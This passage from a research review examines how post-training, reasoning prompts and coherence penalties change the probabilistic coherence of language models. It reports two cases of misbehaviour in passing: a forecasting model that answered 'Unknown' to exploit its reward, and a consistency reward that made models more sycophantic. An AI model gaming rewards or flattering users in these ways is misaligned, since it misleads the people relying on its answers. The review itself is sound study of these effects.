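The starting point was apparently an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. The study lists only instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and its full results give the same figures, 0.365 and 0.591, for the instruct version of Llama 3.3. If so, the comparison shows what additional RLHF did to a model that had already been post-trained. If the figures are for Llama 3.3, the two models also differ in other ways, because Nemotron derives from Llama 3.1.

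The change in deviation from the product rule is too small to rely on. Llama 3.3's average deviation was 0.286, so a 15% increase is about 0.043. The standard error given for that model's entailment violations implies that only about 39 two-step questions yielded usable results. With that many, the average deviation has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly as large as the change. Even if all 200 questions had yielded usable results, the change would be less than two standard errors.

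Matta and colleagues describe RLHF's effect on coherence in three ways. In the abstract, they write that RLHF improved usefulness, in which they include calibration and discrimination, without restoring coherence. In the results, they report that calibration improved modestly while discrimination fell to chance, and they conclude that RLHF reduces coherence. In the discussion, they call the effect an open question, which is the description that best fits the data.

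### Reasoning

In the same study, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced the deviation from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144 and the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. Rewording a question changed the model's confidence about as much with this instruction as without it (0.488 against 0.498). The reduction in deviation from the product rule is more than twice as large as the change attributed to RLHF, although it probably rests on equally few questions.

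Both measurements come from the same weights under different prompts, so they show that reasoning text can make a model's answers more coherent, but not what RLVR does to a model that already reasons. The study included a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, but reports no results for it on the two-step questions. The Qwen reasoning model from the main experiment had a deviation of 0.257, within the range of 0.244 to 0.320 for the instruction-tuned models, but this compares different families on samples of different sizes. Longer reasoning does not necessarily help, since Potash found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the reasoning.

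Further training looks better in a test of how models combine evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) paired a finding that supports a claim with one that refutes the claim, made by reversing the direction of the effect. If the two findings are independent, their joint effect on the claim's odds should equal the product of their separate effects. With thinking mode disabled, Qwen3 deviated from this product by 7.54 decibels, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. Three versions with additional training all deviated by less. Like the BCC, this tests updating, and a model could pass it while breaking the complement rule.

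### Coherence without commitment

A fall in violations after a training stage may mean only that the model has stopped committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, call this vacuous coherence. They gave small models a set of premises and asked, in separate queries, whether a conclusion followed and whether its negation followed. They read out the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no", and counted a violation only when the two shares summed to more than 1:

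$$v = \max\bigl(0,\; p(A) + p(\text{not }A) - 1\bigr)$$

A model that answers "no" to everything gets a perfect score of zero. To detect this, the paper also reports the sum itself and how often the model clearly favored one side.

| Model | Mean sum | Mean violation | Took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% |
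| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% |

Judged only by violations, Qwen2.5 3B is by far the most coherent model, but it took a side on only 15 of the 204 problems. Declining was correct for the 62 problems whose premises settled neither the conclusion nor its negation, but the model also declined on more than 90% of the other 142.

The complement rule concerns whether a claim is true, not whether it follows from given premises, so it does not quite apply here. If these were probabilities of truth, a sum of 0.115 would violate the rule by 0.885. A test that counts sums below 1 as well as above it would detect this behavior, while one that counts only how often a model affirms both sides would score it well. The choice of test therefore matters when comparing training stages. If a base model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and post-training lowers both to 0.1, the excess over 1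 falls from 0.2 to zero, but the sum's distance from 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.8. Mohammad and Hasan did not compare base and post-trained versions of the same model, so it is unknown whether post-training does this in practice.

Tests of updating can also reward uninformative models. Imran and colleagues decided against measuring the squared difference between expected and observed updates because a model that gave every token the same probability would score perfectly. They suspect that an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found no improvement in Bayesian consistency because it used an error-based measure.

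### Tests on successive checkpoints

Researchers have put the same questions to successive checkpoints of one model, but not to measure coherence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested how susceptible public checkpoints of Tülu and OLMo were to cues in the prompt. The final reinforcement learning stage made the models more susceptible but hardly changed their confidence when there was no cue. Greater susceptibility could reduce coherence, because related questions often contain different cues, but the study did not ask related questions.

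*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned successors on producing random samples from a given distribution. The instruction-tuned models could describe distributions that they could not sample from. Confidence estimated by sampling from a post-trained model may therefore be a poor guide to its underlying credences.

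Other before-and-after comparisons test choices rather than credences. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) examined how instruction tuning and RLHF affect biases known from human decision-making, such as the pull of a decoy option. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found that the base version of GLM-4.5 kept seven graded versions of an option in order in 10.1% of comparisons, while the post-trained hybrid did so in 79.5% with reasoning off. However, the study scored the base model by token probabilities and the hybrid by repeated forced choices.

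A proper test across stages would need rules that involve more than a claim and its negation. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) illustrates why. It trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO to predict letters from a hidden process. Without a term that anchored them to the base model's probabilities, training multiplied the models' log-odds by ten to twenty.

Suppose training did the same to a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and the base model had coherent credences of 0.4 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.7 in "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. Multiplying the log-odds by ten turns these into 0.017, 0.0002 and 0.9998. Each claim and its negation still sum to 1, so the model would still pass a test of the complement rule. But the credences in A and B sum to less than 0.02, while the credence in "A or B" is nearly 1. A bettor who buys a share in A and a share in B and sells a share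 in "A or B" makes a guaranteed profit of about 0.33 per unit staked.

This kind of amplification could thus make a coherent model badly incoherent without erasing the information it has learned. In the same study, the hidden process could be decoded about equally well from the internal activity of the base and post-trained models in three released Qwen pairs. This is evidence about internal states, not credences, but it is consistent with the possibility that post-training mainly changes how the information reaches the output.

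Existing materials would allow a direct test of whether coherence changes across training stages. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints for successive stages, and Andrews and Sarkar's betting test, which they ran on stock returns, covers many linked claims at once without an answer key. Every checkpoint would need the same prompt and more than one readout, because saturation of a readout at only one stage could be mistaken for a change in coherence.

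## Training experiments that lower or raise coherence

A few researchers have changed a model's training and then measured its coherence. In small models, training directly against specific coherence violations can nearly eliminate them. Training only on correct answers has mixed effects and can make some violations worse.

### Self-training in an artificial language

In an early experiment, Betz and Richardson (*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, 2023) trained 60 small T5 models on an artificial language with 200 names and two verbs, R ("comes before") and S ("comes after"). T5 models learn by filling in missing words. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each collection of training texts, and each author had a consistent ranking of the names that partly differed from the others'. A model's credence in "a R b" was the probability it gave to R when the verb was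 missing.

The trained models broke several rules of probability even though every author was consistent. For example, their credences changed when the same premises appeared in a different order. They followed the complement rule from the start, but this is weak evidence of coherence. The negation of "a R b" is "a S b", so both credences came from the same blank, where the probabilities of R and S sum to almost 1 once the model has learned that no other word fits.

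Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own inferences for 300 steps. At each step, the model continued texts that began with statements it was confident in, then trained on the highest-scoring results, mixed with some of the original texts. Afterwards, the order of premises mattered less, and the models came closer to satisfying the rule that c(A | B) × c(B) equals c(B | A) × c(A).

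Violations of transitivity also became less common. The test required the credence in "a before c" to be at least the credence in "a before b" times the credence in "b before c", and some models initially failed it more than 15% of the time. But coherent credences can fail this test. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) found that models of this kind follow the share of authors who assert each sentence. Suppose three authors rank three names as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and only one puts a before c. Credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 fail the test because 1/3 is less than 4/9, but they are coherent because they are an average of three possible rankings. Fewer failures may therefore mean that the model's credences moved toward a single ranking without becoming more coherent.

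Betz and Richardson also taught the models a new statement that contradicted what all the authors believed. Models that kept training on their own inferences learned it without a significant loss of probabilistic coherence. In models that trained on the new statement alone, violations of both probability rules and logical rules rose sharply. In this toy language at least, learning a new statement damaged coherence unless the model also worked out its consequences.

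### Incoherence across question formats

Dragonevskiy ran experiments on ordinary language models and wrote down the success criteria before each one. The first measured the coherence of four instruction-tuned models without training them. Dragonevskiy gave the models 600 groups of related claims, some about real places and people and some about fictional ones, and took credences from their answer probabilities. The table gives arbitrage profits per unit staked, which cannot exceed 0.5 for a pair of claims.

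| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules within one format, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Claim and negation, Russian yes/no, median | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Claim and negation, English true/false, median | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in both formats, mean | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if all four medians in the top row were below 0.05, and they were. The other rows come from a later exploratory analysis, which suggests that the overall median hid problems, because a model that gives confident answers can easily satisfy the rules for paraphrases, conjunctions and transitivity. The smallest model's median of 0.472 on negation in Russian means that it typically gave a claim and its negation nearly the same extreme answer.

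The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but its median violation was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy attributes these larger violations to the model's uncertainty about those facts.

The gaps between formats are consistent with the theorem about two authors with different styles but are not a test of it. The two formats also differ in language, so the gaps may reflect translation as well as the form of the question.

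Some apparent incoherence came from the readout. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. A third format, with numbered choices, gave answers that barely correlated with those from the other two. The standard check, which requires the expected answers to receive at least half the probability, missed these errors, but comparing the same claim across formats exposed them.

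### Adding an arbitrage penalty

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a loss that combines up to three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \lambda \times \text{arbitrage profit} + \mu\,(c-t)^2$$

The first term is log loss on yes-or-no questions with known answers. The second penalizes the profit from two kinds of bet, one on a claim and its negation and the other on the same claim in two formats:

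$$\frac{|c(A)+c(\text{not }A)-1|}{2} \qquad\qquad \frac{|c_1(A)-c_2(A)|}{2}$$

The third term is a Brier score, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. It applies to the claims used in the bets and to their negations, whenever the truth is known.

**Collapse without the Brier term.** The initial training runs used λ = 1 and no Brier term. On new claims, the penalty reduced the median negation violation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required combining two comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. The penalty is zero in both cases because the credences in a claim and its negation still sum to 1.

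The loss on facts should have discouraged collapse, since a credence of 0.5 in a known fact gives a log loss of 0.69. The collapsed runs therefore probably got stuck without minimizing the combined loss. One run that did not collapse reached 85.5% accuracy on facts with a median negation violation of 0.006, so a model could satisfy both terms.

The next experiment combined all three terms by adding the Brier term with μ = 0.5. It also lowered λ to 0.3 and used ten runs. A later comparison kept the Brier term but removed the penalty, to separate their effects.

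| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and Brier | Facts, Brier and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Gap between formats, mean profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity violation, mean | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not reported | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on combined comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | not reported | 91.4% |

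Fine-tuning on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. Transitivity violations, measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting them, rose more than fivefold, but only to two cents per dollar staked. The starting model's low figure may not show coherence, because its accuracy was near chance and a model that answers every comparison the same way never violates transitivity. The change in negation violations was smaller than the variation between runs.

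With all three terms, negation violations nearly disappeared, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher than after training on facts alone. Transitivity violations fell below their original level even though the penalty did not cover them. The model combined comparisons correctly 91% of the time, so this drop cannot come from giving every comparison the same answer.

The Brier term alone cut the negation violation from 0.282 to 0.118, a factor of about 2.4, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.0015, a further factor of about 80. The Brier term did not narrow the gap between formats, so the reduction in that gap came from the penalty.

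Whether the Brier term prevented collapse is less certain. With it, four runs at the original penalty strength of λ = 1 averaged 85.0% accuracy on facts and 95.1% on combined comparisons. But this experiment also began saving the best checkpoint of each run, judged by accuracy and coherence on separate validation questions. Selecting checkpoints this way could have been enough to avoid collapse in some runs, and no run used it with the penalty but without the Brier term. Even with both changes, only eight of the ten main runs met the stability criterion, the minimum set in advance.

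The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, which is from a different model family. Training with all three terms gave higher accuracy than training on facts alone and a lower mean negation violation (0.076 compared with 0.221). Coherence mostly carried over to a new wording of negation, with a median violation of 0.005 compared with 0.126. In another experiment, a small network had to find profitable bets among equal numbers of real and fake ones without knowing which were which. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones, and the language model it trained was about as coherent as before. Developers might therefore not need to list every logical relation by hand.

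### Larger models and extreme confidence

The same settings were less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. Negation violations fell from 0.118 to zero, but three other criteria failed. The gap between formats shrank by a factor of 1.9, just short of the required 2. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy, which made the average accuracy too low, and another narrowly missed the stability threshold. Dragonevskiy later tried a weaker penalty in two runs and a stronger Brier term in two others, and none of the four collapsed. This suggests the settings need adjusting for each model size, but four exploratory runs are too few to establish that.

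Training the 7B model on facts alone also hurt its coherence. In two of the four runs, the rule for choosing the best checkpoint selected the untrained model, because coherence on the validation questions worsened faster than accuracy improved.

Dragonevskiy also checked whether the low medians in the opening experiment came from saturation, meaning credences close to 0 or 1. Each credence received a score based on its entropy, from 0 for a credence of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. Even its 10th percentiles were between 0.70 and 0.94, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. The 3B model was similarly extreme, while the 1.5B model was more moderate. Part of the apparent improvement in coherence with size therefore came from extreme confidence.

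SmolLM3, also a 3B model, was much more confident about real entities than fictional ones, as a well-informed model should be. Dragonevskiy suggests that Qwen's RLHF may explain the difference, but none of the experiments tested a base model.

The training experiments did not measure calibration either, and badly calibrated credences near 0 or 1 could pass every coherence test Dragonevskiy used. The Brier term discourages such credences on the training claims but does not guarantee calibration on new claims.

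Dragonevskiy designed, ran and judged all of these experiments alone, and kept the success criteria as dated files in the project folder rather than registering them publicly. The results include failed criteria, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the test claims came from the same templates as the training claims. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a penalty can make a small model coherent on simple templated claims, but much weaker evidence about large models answering ordinary questions.

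### Beliefs that change when payoffs appear

A model's credence in an event should not depend on what someone stands to gain or lose from it, unless the payoffs are evidence about the event. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as one of a student who might drop out, and asked each model five times for the probability of the event. In a new session, they gave the same description with the losses from acting unnecessarily and from failing to act, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

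The costs determine which decision is best but not how likely the event is. If unnecessary support for the student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever its credence in a dropout is at least

$$\frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 0.09$$

Naming the costs still shifted the models' stated probabilities by 0.10 to 0.27, depending on the model and prompt, after correction for random variation between answers. A shift of 0.20 amounts to an arbitrage profit of 0.10. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

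Yamin and colleagues used SFT to correct this. Each training example asked for a decision, and its target answer gave the probability the model had originally stated without the costs, followed by the best decision for that probability. Training on answers without reasoning reduced the shifts to between 0.02 and 0.12.

| Test questions | Effect on the remaining shift |
|---|---|
| New way of describing the costs | At most 0.02 larger |
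| New subject area | Two to three times as large |

The models therefore learned to ignore new descriptions of the costs, but what they learned carried over less well to new subjects. Their decisions, by contrast, improved about as much on new subjects as on familiar ones, but less when the description of the costs was new. Training on answers with reasoning helped stabilize the stated probabilities of the four smaller models, but the largest Gemma and Qwen models kept theirs about as stable by reasoning without any training.

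This experiment shows that credences can become more stable across contexts without a special loss term. It used ordinary log loss on one example at a time, and the training data linked the contexts by repeating the same probability in each. The results concern only the stability of a single credence, not the complement or conjunction rule. Because the targets were the model's own probabilities, training could preserve a badly calibrated credence as easily as a well-calibrated one.

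### Repairing credences at answer time

A developer can also ask a model a group of related questions and then adjust its credences without changing the model. Projection replaces the credences with the nearest coherent set. If a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, projection changes these to 0.65 and 0.35.

Dragonevskiy applied projection to the untrained 1.5B model on 206 pairs of claims. Accuracy on claims and their negations rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but accuracy on pairs that state the same claim in different ways fell from 50.0% to 46.8%.

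When a model gives the same answer to a claim and its negation, projection keeps the answer with the more extreme credence and reverses the other, which can raise or lower accuracy. In the example, the model first answers "yes" to both, so exactly one answer is right. After projection, it answers "yes" to the claim and "no" to the negation, so both answers are right or both are wrong. Accuracy improves only if the more extreme credence is right more than half the time. The dominance result guarantees that projection improves the total Brier score, but not that it increases the number of correct answers.

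Dragonevskiy compares these figures with the 84.8% accuracy of the model trained with all three terms. That comparison favors training, because the trained model had also learned facts. A fairer test would apply projection to the model trained on facts alone, which was already 83.2% accurate.

Projection guarantees coherence only among the questions it includes, and someone has to ask all of them and specify how they are related. Asking related questions in a single prompt nearly eliminated incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, but it has the same drawback. Training takes more work at the start, but afterwards a user can ask one question alone and still get a credence that is coherent with the model's other credences.

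### Rewards for correct forecasts and for consistency

Reinforcement learning can change coherence even if the reward never compares one answer with another. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained reasoning model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting platform. For the news questions, the reward for an answer with stated confidence q was

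$$R = 2z - (q-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used, plus an extra point for a correct answer. Without the extra point, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because it had little to gain from attempting hard questions. With it, this happened about 4% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues then ran the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues developed for forecasts. The table gives some of the results in the same logarithmic measure of betting profit.

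| Rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Entailment | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Same question in different words | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Disjunction | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Complement | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average violation fell by about 15%, although the paper's main text reports a 44% improvement. Violations of the complement rule grew by 46%. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5, raising the probability of its negation from 0.70 to 0.74 increases the violation by roughly that much, from about 0.043 to 0.063.

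The same training improved calibration on new forecasting questions and on three general benchmarks, so one stage of training can improve a model's calibration while making it less coherent on the simplest rule of probability. The comparison covers only one model and has no margins of error, so it doesn't show that rewards of this kind usually have this effect.

Other researchers have rewarded consistency directly. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training data included sequences of flips for every coin but stated the probability for only half of them. The model learned to produce suitable flips for the other half but could not accurately state their probabilities of heads.

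The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 40 of the coins with unstated probabilities. The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the probability it stated, so a model that produced 70 heads in 100 flips got the highest reward by stating 0.7. On ten coins left out of this stage, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins did about as well, at 0.62.

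The reward made the model's stated confidence match its sampled confidence. That is a kind of consistency, but the experiment did not test whether credences in different claims were consistent with each other. A model's stated and sampled confidence could match on every claim, and its credences could still break the complement rule.

Andrews cites two more training results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on a self-consistency loss, which reduced violations of the martingale property. This property requires a model's current credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have after seeing more data. Qiu and colleagues used SFT to teach models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

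The broader proposals are still largely untested. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the arbitrage profit of a whole group of answers as a reinforcement learning reward, but they have not trained a model this way. Training with Dragonevskiy's penalty is the closest test so far, although it covered only pairs of claims and used gradient descent on answer probabilities.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues recommend pairing any consistency reward with an ordinary loss or reward for each answer, to rule out trivial solutions. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs show that an ordinary loss is not always enough. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a consistency reward meant to stop answers from changing with the user's views made models more sycophantic.
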